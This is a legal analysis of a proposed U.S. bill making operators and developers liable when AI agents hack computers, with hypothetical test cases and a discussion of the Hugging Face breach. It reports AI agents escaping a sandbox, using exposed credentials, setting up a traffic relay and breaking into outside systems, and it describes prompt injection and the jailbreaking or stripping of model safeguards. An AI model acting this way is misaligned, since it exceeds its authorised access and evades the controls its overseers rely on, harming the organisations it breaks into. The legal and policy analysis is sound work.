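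Instructing an agent to obey the law is weaker protection. In a hypothetical case from the Mondaq article, a hospital tells its billing agent to maximize receipts without breaking the law, and the agent inflates the bills anyway. The hospital could cite its instruction as evidence of care, but a prosecutor could use it to argue that the hospital had seen the danger. The instruction would give the hospital very little protection if the agent had ignored it before.

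### Whose recklessness counts

If the final text resembles MeriTalk's summary, a court will have to decide what it means for an *agent* to act recklessly. It could ask whether a human who did the same thing would be judged reckless, or whether the operator was reckless in running the agent.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a "Fictive Approach" to the former, in which an AI agent counts as violating the law if a human would have violated it by taking the same action. For recklessness, a jury would also need a substitute for awareness of the risk, and an agent's reasoning logs might provide one. The logs from the Hugging Face breach would be powerful evidence, since agents noted in them that the attack was outside their tasks. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behavior.

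A bigger problem is that this approach ignores the operator's own fault. An operator who took every sensible precaution would be liable if the agent behaved recklessly and the operator knew it was running. A careless operator, however, could avoid liability. Suppose an operator gives an agent a list of passwords without checking whose they are, and the agent has no reason to doubt that it may use them. A human assistant in the agent's position would not be reckless to use them, so the operator would not be liable.

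Judging only the agent could also be unconstitutional when the defendant is an individual. The Mondaq article quotes a federal appeals court's rule that due process generally forbids imprisoning someone "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness". The objection is weaker for companies, which can't go to prison and are already liable for some crimes by their employees.

The bill is better read as judging the operator, because that reading fits Hawley's op-ed, in which users are the reckless ones, and avoids the constitutional problem. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, similarly argued on a panel that the law would focus on what a company did instead of treating the AI model as the responsible party (Keith 2026, *Panel*). However, the agent is the subject of "recklessly causes" in MeriTalk's sentence, and many judges give a sponsor's op-ed little weight against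 the words of a statute.

The Mondaq article cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should hold the people and companies using them to objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. Courts would ask whether the operator took enough care or, under strict liability, only whether the agent caused harm. Nobody would have to prove what the operator was thinking. This would remove the incentive that a recklessness standard gives operators not to look closely at their agents, since those who don't are harder to convict. However, it would also make people liable for risks they hadn't noticed, which is easier to justify in a lawsuit than in a criminal trial.

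Congress could settle when an operator is liable by writing the bill to cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will hack.

### How the test differs from the existing offense

Anyone guilty of the CFAA's existing reckless-damage offense has already done wrong by breaking in on purpose. Under the bill, the operator would start by running an agent, which is legal. Only recklessness would then separate a criminal from an ordinary user, so the definition of recklessness would matter much more than it does now.

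The operator would also have to be reckless about a different risk, which is that the agent will enter a server at all. A human hacker may instead be reckless about crashing a server he has already entered.

The bill may also change which kinds of access are covered. In the official text, GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, the reckless-damage offense covers access "without authorization" but doesn't mention exceeding authorized access. It therefore applies more clearly to outsiders than to people who exceed what their valid login allows. Many agents have valid logins. It's unclear from MeriTalk's phrase "computer hacking" whether the bill would cover an agent that uses its own login to enter a customer's system and then opens and deletes files it isn't authorized to access.

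### Five test cases

Suppose a retailer's coding agent wipes a supplier's stock database while trying to correct an error. The agent has caused damage, but it may not have hacked the database. It broke in if it used an administrator's password it had found in some old code. If it used a login the supplier had given it for deleting records, it didn't break in, and the dispute belongs in contract or negligence law.

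The retailer's liability would then depend on whether the bill's wording requires a jury to judge the agent or the retailer. A jury would probably find the agent reckless, since a human programmer who did the same would be. If it had to judge the retailer instead, it would have to consider what the staff knew. They might well be reckless if they had left the agent unsupervised after it had misused passwords before, but probably not if this was the first sign of trouble.

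An employee who installs an agent without telling the IT department is clearly running it knowingly, but it is less clear whether her employer is. Companies can be guilty of crimes that employees commit for them on the job, and federal courts have applied that rule even when the employee broke company policy. If the employee was using the agent for work, the company may therefore have "knowingly" run it too, even if no manager had heard of it.

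An employer that finds the agent and leaves it running can't claim ignorance from then on. It may also become responsible for what the agent has already done, at least in a civil case. *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that under the doctrine of ratification, the law may treat people who knowingly accept the benefits of an unauthorized act as having authorized it. Whether the employee herself was reckless would depend on what she knew. If she had read a company policy that described break-ins by unapproved agents, that would be strong evidence against her.

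A third case involves prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them. For example, a travel agency's booking agent might read such a page and use the agency's passwords to damage an airline's system. The person who planted the instructions would already be guilty under paragraph (a)(5)(A) of the CFAA if they intended the damage.

The travel agency's liability is uncertain. If the agent's conduct counts, liability depends largely on how the agent was tricked. A human clerk who attacked an airline because an anonymous web page told him to would be reckless, but a clerk fooled by a convincing message from the airline might not be. If the agency's own conduct counts, it would probably not be liable unless it had given the agent powerful passwords and unrestricted web access despite specific warnings about this kind of attack.

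A hobbyist might download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own hardware, and build an agent around it. He is clearly the operator, and there may be no company monitoring the agent or able to shut it down. Suppose he has removed the model's safety limits because it kept refusing to help with his crime novel. He then gives the agent full control of his computer and asks it to find some rare research papers, and while he sleeps it breaks into a university library's computer system.

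Removing the limits would look bad in court, but it wouldn't prove he was thinking about hacking. His liability would probably depend on his messages, his search history and any earlier misbehavior by the agent. If the court judged the agent instead, none of this would matter, and he would probably be liable. If several people had modified the model before he downloaded it, a court might also have to decide how much to blame them. The experts on the panel that Keith covered considered such models a hard case for liability.

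The clearest case is a security firm that uses an agent to attack a client's system with the client's permission. As long as the agent stays within that permission, its access is authorized and there is no hacking, whatever mental state the bill requires. The firm depends entirely on the permission because the CFAA exempts authorized investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not private security testing.

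If a firm is testing a client's security and its agent enters the computers of the client's cloud provider, the client's permission may not cover the intrusion. If the bill required only knowledge that an agent could hack, the firm would be more exposed to liability than most operators, because it chose the agent for that ability. A recklessness standard would be fairer. Under that standard, the firm would have a good defense if it had technically restricted the agent to the client's addresses and monitored it during the test, and a weaker defense if it had only given the agent a list of targets.

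### Whether ordinary users could face prosecution

The test's main danger is that it could make criminals of people who have no real control over their agents. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that an experimental OpenAI agent called Operator spent someone's money without permission. That wasn't hacking, but it shows how an agent can surprise its user. Someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight can't inspect the model or predict each step. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about shoppers. The CFAA's $5,000 threshold wouldn't fully protect such users, because reckless damage below it can still be a misdemeanor.

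The usual reply is that recklessness excludes honest mistakes. Under the Model Penal Code, a mistake of fact is a defense if it means the person lacked the required mental state. A user who sincerely believed an agent would stay within its permissions hasn't consciously disregarded the risk that it wouldn't, even if the belief was careless. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) quotes *Counterman*'s description of recklessness as a "deliberate decision to endanger another", which does not fit well with using an agent to book a flight.

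This reply is persuasive only if the bill requires courts to judge the operator. If they must judge the agent instead, a user's honest mistake is irrelevant, and the user is protected only by the requirement that they knew an agent was running. Even under the better reading, juries have to infer what the user was aware of from the circumstances. Many agents display warnings or ask for approval before they act, and a prosecutor could argue that a user who clicked "allow" every time knew about the risk and ignored it. The user could answer that nearly everyone clicks through such warnings, so doing so isn't a gross deviation from normal behavior.

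Even if careless users are protected from prosecution, a victim could still sue them for negligence, without having to prove that they were aware of the risk. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a white paper from Stanford's legal technology center, which argues that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself create a gap in civil responsibility.

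## When the developer of an agent would be liable

The bill would hold developers to a stricter standard than operators. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it "knew, or had reason to know, of an AI agent's hacking capabilities". That sentence is the best available account of the test, but it leaves unclear whether the agent must have harmed anyone for the developer to be liable.

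The civil part must involve harm, because victims need a loss before they can claim compensation. The criminal part might not require harm. Read literally, it would make a developer guilty for releasing a poorly protected agent, even if the agent never hacked anything. The senators probably don't intend this, since Hawley said companies should be responsible "for any damage that is caused". A well-drafted law would also require a link between the missing safeguard and the harm. Hawley's AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill on AI products, requires a developer's lack of reasonable care to be "a proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct cause, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* (2025) reported.

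### What the developer must know

Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, people have reason to know a fact if a reasonable person with their information would infer it, even if they don't infer it themselves. If a developer's engineers watch an agent get into a test server by guessing the password, the company has reason to know that the agent can hack, even if the engineers dismiss it as a glitch.

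The reported test is easier to meet than recklessness, the standard Hawley described. A reckless developer is aware of a substantial risk that its agent *will* hack and ignores it, in a gross deviation from normal behavior. The reported test only requires that the developer had information showing that its agent *can* hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

Anthropic's incidents illustrate the difference. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic had told its models during hacking tests that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected. The models got into the live systems of three organizations, two of which hadn't noticed. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the mistake, nobody consciously disregarded the risk, so the company was probably not reckless. But it knew that its models might be able to hack, and a jury could find that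 a reasonable developer would have checked the connection.

The reported standard for civil cases is already common in liability law. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, explains that companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known their products were dangerous. Dickinson Wright expects plaintiffs to make a similar argument about agents under existing negligence law. The bill would therefore mostly give victims a federal claim in addition to those they can already bring under state law.

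It would be a much bigger change for prosecutors. Paragraph (a)(1) of the CFAA, which protects national security secrets, similarly applies to people with "reason to believe" that the information could be used to injure the United States. But they must also have knowingly accessed a computer without permission and willfully kept the information or passed it on, according to the statute as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Fraud and Related Activity in Connection with Computers*. Federal drug law is closer to the bill, because it punishes people who sell certain chemicals with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will make illegal drugs from them. Those sellers must still have reason to expect a crime, while a developer would only need reason to know that its agent was capable of one.

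The Supreme Court is wary of convicting people on this kind of standard. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), it overturned a conviction for making threats because the jury instructions required only that a reasonable person would see the defendant's posts as threatening. However, the statute in that case didn't specify a mental state, so the decision wouldn't necessarily stop Congress from choosing a low one.

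Anyone who builds a good coding agent has reason to know that it could probably hack, so liability in most cases against leading AI companies would depend on the safeguards.

### Developers' own tests as evidence

Leading AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. The cards usually cover hacking. Courts generally let prosecutors and plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, so a jury could see a card that reported a high score on hacking tests.

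OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach would be just as useful. In it, OpenAI explained that it uses hacking tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A company that tests for this reason can hardly argue that a high score gave it no reason to know.

The government can also put a developer on notice. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities he said were so advanced that the Commerce Department restricted access to them, according to his office. After an order like that, a developer would find it very hard to deny knowing about its model's hacking abilities.

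A system card could also be evidence against companies other than the one that published it. Suppose a software company builds a billing agent on another firm's model and never tests whether the agent can hack. If the model's card reported that the model was good at hacking, it would probably give the software company reason to know that its agent could hack, at least if the card was easy to find. A low score on hacking tests would help a developer's defense but wouldn't be decisive, because a model may do badly in one test setup and much better with different tools.

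### Whether the test would reward ignorance

If test results can be evidence against a developer, the bill might discourage testing. A company that never ran a hacking test would have no score for prosecutors to use. Other companies might keep testing but record less or stop publishing their results, so the public would know less about what agents can do.

"Reason to know" is usually said to cover developers who avoid learning the truth. It is easier to prove than willful blindness because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the developer avoided the truth deliberately. A developer who hadn't tested a model would still know how well it writes code, how its predecessors scored and what similar models did in 2026.

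But "reason to know" may not require anyone to investigate. The Restatement distinguishes it, as depending on information a person already has, from "should know", which also covers facts a careful person would have found out. 葉's Chinese summary of the bill uses a phrase closer to "should have known", under which a court could fault a developer just for skipping a test. A translator could easily have missed the distinction, so MeriTalk's English wording is the better guide. Under that wording, a small developer whose model had a surprising new ability might escape liability because it had never checked for it.

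The safeguards requirement makes this strategy risky. A developer that hasn't measured what its agent can do would struggle to explain why its precautions were adequate, and a court could treat testing as one of those precautions. A written risk assessment of the kind Cohen and colleagues recommended would prove that the developer knew about the danger, but it might also prove that the developer took sensible steps.

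The incentive not to test is therefore probably weak for the leading developers, which already have reason to know, and stronger for small ones. A separate duty to test would remove that incentive. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require developers to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new models. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so small developers would be exempt.

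### How a court might decide what is reasonable

To decide whether a company was careless, courts often start with what others in its industry do. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expects that companies will need to build in limits on an agent's authority, human oversight, logs and security controls from the start. If most developers had these, one that didn't would look careless. Jones Walker, another law firm, suggested that a mismatch among the authority a company gave its agent, the safeguards it adopted and what the agent did could also be evidence against the company.

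A developer can be liable even if it followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast. Few tugs carried working radios, but the court held the company liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI couldn't win just by showing that other labs had the same weaknesses. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are settled.

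State laws would offer some guidance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. A developer that ignored its own framework would give plaintiffs excellent evidence. Following it would prove less, because SB 53 concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach was nowhere near that scale, so a framework could meet California's requirements but include little about preventing a similar one. California may ask for more. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that in November the state proposed safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

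More detailed guidance could come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York, would give NIST a year to write standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, published by Gottheimer's office, lists the power to revoke an agent's access at any time among the bill's aims. Courts often accept voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, so these could affect companies that never agreed to follow them.

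No court could reasonably expect a person to approve everything an agent does. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the September Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently admitted that even good safeguards may fail. The admission could help them, since reasonable precautions don't have to be perfect. But a company that expects its safeguards to fail occasionally also has more reason to limit what its agents can access.

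### The Hand formula

A court could also compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand, who had written the tugboat decision, set out this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so P is best understood as how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

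Suppose a company supplies a hospital with a billing agent, and a break-in by the agent would cost its victims $10 million. The company considers blocking all outside connections except those on an approved list. It could also have a person approve each connection. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Yearly chance of a break-in | Expected harm avoided per year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
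| Block unapproved connections | $50,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | 1.5% × $10 million = $150,000 | Yes |
| Also have a person approve each connection | $400,000 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 0.4% × $10 million = $40,000 | No |

The answer changes if the potential harm is greater. If a break-in could shut down an emergency room and cost $200 million, human approval would avoid $800,000 of expected harm a year, twice the cost of the approval.

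The formula's accuracy depends on the numbers put into it, and nobody knows the probability that a particular agent will break into something. Companies' reports of past incidents would help, but lawyers on each side would still hire experts with very different estimates. Most judges and juries use the formula loosely, to organize the arguments.

The "reasonable safeguards" standard comes from civil law, and in a criminal case a developer could argue that it is too vague to tell companies what they must do. Courts would probably reject that argument, because in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though businesses had to judge for themselves which restraints of trade were unreasonable. Still, Congress could give fairer warning by listing minimum safeguards or by protecting developers that met a NIST standard.

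### The ban on suits over negligent design

The CFAA already contains a sentence that could block victims' suits under the developer provision. Paragraph (g), which allows victims to sue, ends by barring suits "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added this sentence in 2001, after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2 billion in a CFAA suit over faulty floppy disk controllers. An agent is software, and failing to give it reasonable safeguards looks very much like designing it negligently. If Congress created a developer offense but left paragraph (g) alone, developers would ask courts to dismiss victims' suits under that sentence.

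Victims could reply that they were suing over a violation of the new offense, and that courts normally let a newer, more specific provision prevail over an older, general one. They could also argue that the developer made its mistake in running or monitoring the agent, not in designing it. That second argument would work better against a company like OpenAI, which ran its own agents, than against one that had only sold an agent to someone else.

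The ban would apply only to suits under paragraph (g). It wouldn't affect prosecutions or negligence suits under state law, and it probably wouldn't affect suits by attorneys general, who would have separate authority under the bill.

Neither MeriTalk nor 葉 said whether the bill would amend the ban. Both reported that developers would face civil liability, so the drafters may have changed the ban or created a separate right to sue. If they overlooked the ban, victims could spend years in court finding out whether they can sue. Adding a clause that exempts claims under the new developer provision would avoid this.

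### Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Open-weight models are a difficult case because a developer can't monitor, update or recall a copy that someone has downloaded. For example, a company might release such a model with safeguards, and a stranger might remove them and post the altered version online. A student could then build an agent on that version, and the agent could hack into a bank's computers.

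The company knew the model could hack, and it could have predicted that someone would remove the safeguards. 葉 noted that open-weight models are particularly vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its limits, and to ablation, in which they remove the limits from the model itself. Mindgard, a British security firm, jailbroke Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company might blame the stranger who removed the safeguards, but in negligence cases another person's wrongdoing often doesn't excuse a defendant who should have expected it.

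It is much less clear what the company should have done. It could have left material about hacking out of the training data, tested how easily people could remove the safeguards, or kept the model closed. These steps would have drawbacks, including for people who use open models to defend their systems. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open-weight models strengthen defenses and increase transparency, 葉 reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open-weight models are more likely to do the opposite. A jury applying the Hand formula would have to decide who is right about one particular model, with little evidence.

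Courts would do better to judge a developer by what it knew at release, including how hard the safeguards were to remove and how much more dangerous the model was than those already available. A ruling that removable safeguards were never reasonable would effectively ban the release of any open-weight model that was good at hacking, while a ruling that they were always enough would let a developer comply by adding limits that it knew people would delete.

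A stranger who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result is a more obvious target for liability. That person has arguably built a new version of the model, and certainly knows that it lacks safeguards. Whether the bill would treat them as a developer depends on its definitions, which are not public.

### Customers who tell an agent to hack

Customers who deliberately use an agent to hack are already guilty under the CFAA. As reported, the bill could make the developer liable too, because its test applies whether the agent hacks on its own or on a customer's instructions.

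Critics consider developer liability unfair. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the proposal to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away, and argued that liability should fall on the people who commit the crime. The reported test requires a failure to use reasonable safeguards, so the comparison is a weaker objection to this bill than it would be to a law that made developers responsible for everything their customers did. AI companies also have more control than carmakers, because they can train an agent to refuse, watch for attacks and close a customer's account.

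Suppose a customer asks an agent to break into a competitor's payroll system, and it does. The developer would have trouble explaining why its safeguards didn't stop such an obvious request. Now suppose the customer poses as a security tester and provides a forged letter from the competitor. The developer probably acted reasonably if it checked the letter, monitored the work and shut the agent down once the deception became clear, even though the attack succeeded.

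Warnings would do little in either case. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to accuse agent vendors of failing to warn businesses about the legal and operational risks. Such warnings help prevent accidents, but a customer who wants the agent to hack would see the warning as a reason to use it.

### Applying both tests to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it could be liable as a developer and as an operator, though it would be at greater risk under the developer test.

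OpenAI could hardly deny knowing what its agents could do. It was testing their hacking ability, and by July 5 its responders had found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the internal package server while the agents were active. The company reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, on July 6 and resumed testing the next day.

OpenAI might argue that the law shouldn't cover a model it never sold. OpenAI (2026) described the internal model behind most of the damage as a research prototype and has since deactivated it. But MeriTalk's summary of the developer provision mentions no limit to commercial products, and a law with that limit would leave out much of the conduct that prompted the bill.

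Earlier events raise a harder question about what a company has reason to know. On May 13, one of OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On May 26, other agents found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, where one agent then set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July breach, but both episodes would have been a clear warning to anyone who knew about them. If the evidence was in logs that no employee had read, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI "had" the information. Some courts combine what different employees know and attribute it to the company, but that doesn't resolve the question if no employee knew.

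OpenAI would mainly defend its safeguards. It had put the agents in a sandbox, and on July 9 its network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to get out. After the July outage, it removed a shared credential from new tests, blocked the weak points it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. In the passage quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI called the breach the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", so it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen it.

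However, agents had already used the same server to reach the internet in May and had taken control of it in June. A reasonable developer might have kept the tests offline until it had a second, independent barrier. OpenAI's report also concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The company had a good reason to switch off filters that would have stopped the models from attacking their test targets, but much less reason to run the tests without automatic review that could have raised an alarm when the models attacked anything else.

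Under the Hand formula, a jury would have to weigh the cost of delaying the restart against the expected harm the delay would have prevented. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two more weeks offline would have cost OpenAI $2 million and prevented a break-in costing its victims $30 million. The delay would have been worthwhile if the chance of that break-in without it was above about 7%. After what happened in May and June, a jury might well decide that the chance was higher than that.

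Victims couldn't rely much on the improvements OpenAI made afterward, such as closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and regular automated security tests. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using later fixes to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. A plaintiff could still use the fixes to show that they were feasible if OpenAI denied it.

On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably lose a civil case under the developer test. Prosecutors would have a harder time, because they would have to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate.

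OpenAI would have a better chance of avoiding liability under the operator test. It knowingly ran the agents, and Hugging Face clearly suffered a loss, but prosecutors would also have to prove recklessness. The agents' logs would probably be enough to prove it if the court judged the agents' conduct. But the better reading of the bill is that the court should judge OpenAI's conduct, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company recognized a substantial risk of a break-in and ignored it. The staff who restarted the tests had tried to fix the problem, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. That looks more like bad judgment than conscious disregard, unless internal messages show that someone predicted another escape.

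OpenAI couldn't be guilty under the bill in any case, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened, which in this case was July 2026. Congress has more freedom to impose civil liability for past conduct, but under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that it hasn't done so unless it made that intent clear. The breach would still be useful evidence in later cases, since a developer that has read about it will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to know what its own agents could do.

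## Who could enforce the bill, and whether executives could go to prison

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, federal prosecutors could seek fines and prison terms, attorneys general could ask a judge to stop a company's conduct, and victims could sue for money. The most notable new enforcers are the state attorneys general, who can't currently sue under the CFAA on their residents' behalf. Executives could go to prison, but prosecutors would probably have to prove that the executives personally took part in the offense.

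### Federal prosecutors

Prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The bill would keep that standard, but prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent to break in, which is the hardest element to prove in cases about AI agents.

Under current law, prosecutors might not bring charges for these hacks. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for them. The department's policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorized. Bailey also doubted that amending the CFAA would help, because hacking laws are supposed not to single out particular technologies. But that is a drafting preference, and Congress could satisfy it by covering all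 software that acts on its own.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could claim not to have known this was possible. That argument is weak under the current CFAA, which requires intent, but much stronger under the bill's developer provision.

Prosecutors could choose not to use the bill if it became law. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models with the intention of committing a crime. If the FBI kept to that approach, it would rarely investigate the bill's new offenses, which mainly cover people without that intention. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader view, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

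### Prison terms

The CFAA sets a separate maximum for each offense, as reproduced in *18 USC § 1030*. Actual sentences are often much shorter.

| Offense | Maximum for a first conviction | Maximum after an earlier CFAA conviction |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 years in more serious cases | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 20 years |
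| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage and loss | 1 year | 10 years |

An (a)(2) case is more serious if the hacker wanted financial gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. For damage, the listed harms are those that allow a victim to sue, plus damage to ten or more computers.

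The Congressional Research Service notes that the maximum sentence rises to life in prison when intentional damage causes a death. Reckless damage has no equivalent increase. In Hawley's example, an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room. If a patient died as a result, a first-time offender convicted of reckless damage would face at most five years under the CFAA.

MeriTalk reported that Hawley said his proposal would increase criminal penalties. No published account specifies by how much, and MeriTalk's later summary of the bill doesn't mention longer sentences. Roll Call reported only that the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. The promised increase may therefore mean that more people could face the existing penalties.

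The drafters would still have to choose a maximum prison sentence for each new offense. The operator offense resembles reckless damage, so five years would be a natural choice. The maximum for the developer offense is harder to predict because the CFAA contains nothing very similar.

### Injunctions by attorneys general

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The US attorney general can already seek injunctions against fraud and illegal wiretapping. In 2011 the Justice Department used those powers against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal banking details. But the department has no general power to seek an injunction against hacking, so the bill would fill a gap at the federal level too.

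State attorneys general have less power under the CFAA. A state can sue if someone hacks its own computers, because the act lets any victim sue and counts governments as victims. It can't sue over the hacking of a hospital or a bank within its borders. In those cases, attorneys general rely on state law, as California and Florida have done in their suits against OpenAI. They can also investigate. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, and Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states that has asked the company for information, as Singh reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

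The bill would let every state sue under the same federal law, however weak its own laws were. This power would matter most if the federal government decided not to enforce the law itself. Congress has let states enforce federal laws before, for example on health privacy and spam email. The AI LEAD Act, Hawley's earlier bill on AI products, would also let state attorneys general sue, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

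States seem interested in using such powers. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general sent a letter asking Congress to regulate AI and preserve states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

An attorney general suing for an injunction would normally have to prove only that the facts alleged were more likely true than not, but the suit would still have to involve a hacking offense under the CFAA. If the final text covered only the existing offenses, a state would have to prove an intentional break-in, and the power to sue would be nearly useless against a company whose agents acted on their own. The senators presumably want that power to cover the new offenses as well.

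States might also have to wait until an accidental hack had happened before they could act. The power that MeriTalk described extends to attempts and conspiracies, but those normally require intent. The federal law on fraud injunctions avoids this problem by also covering people who are "about to violate" the law. A state could act earlier if the bill were read to make failing to install safeguards a violation in itself, but that reading would also be the hardest on developers in criminal cases.

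A judge would also want evidence that the conduct was likely to continue or happen again. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 incidents, which would help to show that. The order would have to be specific, since telling a company not to hack anyone gives it little guidance. A judge could instead require the company to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet, or to have staff watch the tests and stop them if an agent escapes.

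As reported, the bill would let attorneys general sue only to block conduct, so they probably couldn't win damages or penalties under it. States that wanted money would have to add claims under their own laws.

An executive could still go to jail for knowingly defying an injunction. If a company ignored the order, the judge could fine it for contempt of court and jail the executive until he or she complied. The state would have to prove that the executive knew about the order and disobeyed it, which could be easier than proving what he or she had known about an agent before it hacked someone.

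### Victims' suits

Victims who meet the CFAA's threshold, usually $5,000 in losses, can already sue for compensation and an injunction. If financial loss is the only harm that qualifies them, they can recover only economic damages. A company could claim the cost of rebuilding its servers, for example, but its customers couldn't claim for the distress of having their files exposed. The CFAA also doesn't provide for punitive damages or make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

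The bill would let victims win without proving that anyone intended the break-in, if Congress dealt with the existing ban on suits over negligent software design. That could allow many more suits, including by people with small losses. Losses to "1 or more persons" count toward the threshold, so customers who each lost a few hundred dollars could try to reach it together.

Even so, many victims, like Hugging Face, wouldn't sue. Some depend on the AI company's products or don't want to publicize a security failure, and others never find out they were hacked. Public enforcers could act without waiting for the victim to sue.

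### How a company commits a crime

A company can be guilty of its employees' crimes. The Supreme Court approved that rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal discounts its managers gave a sugar company. Prosecutors generally have to show that the employee committed the crime on the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

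In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local tourism association. His manager had told him not to do this, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction.

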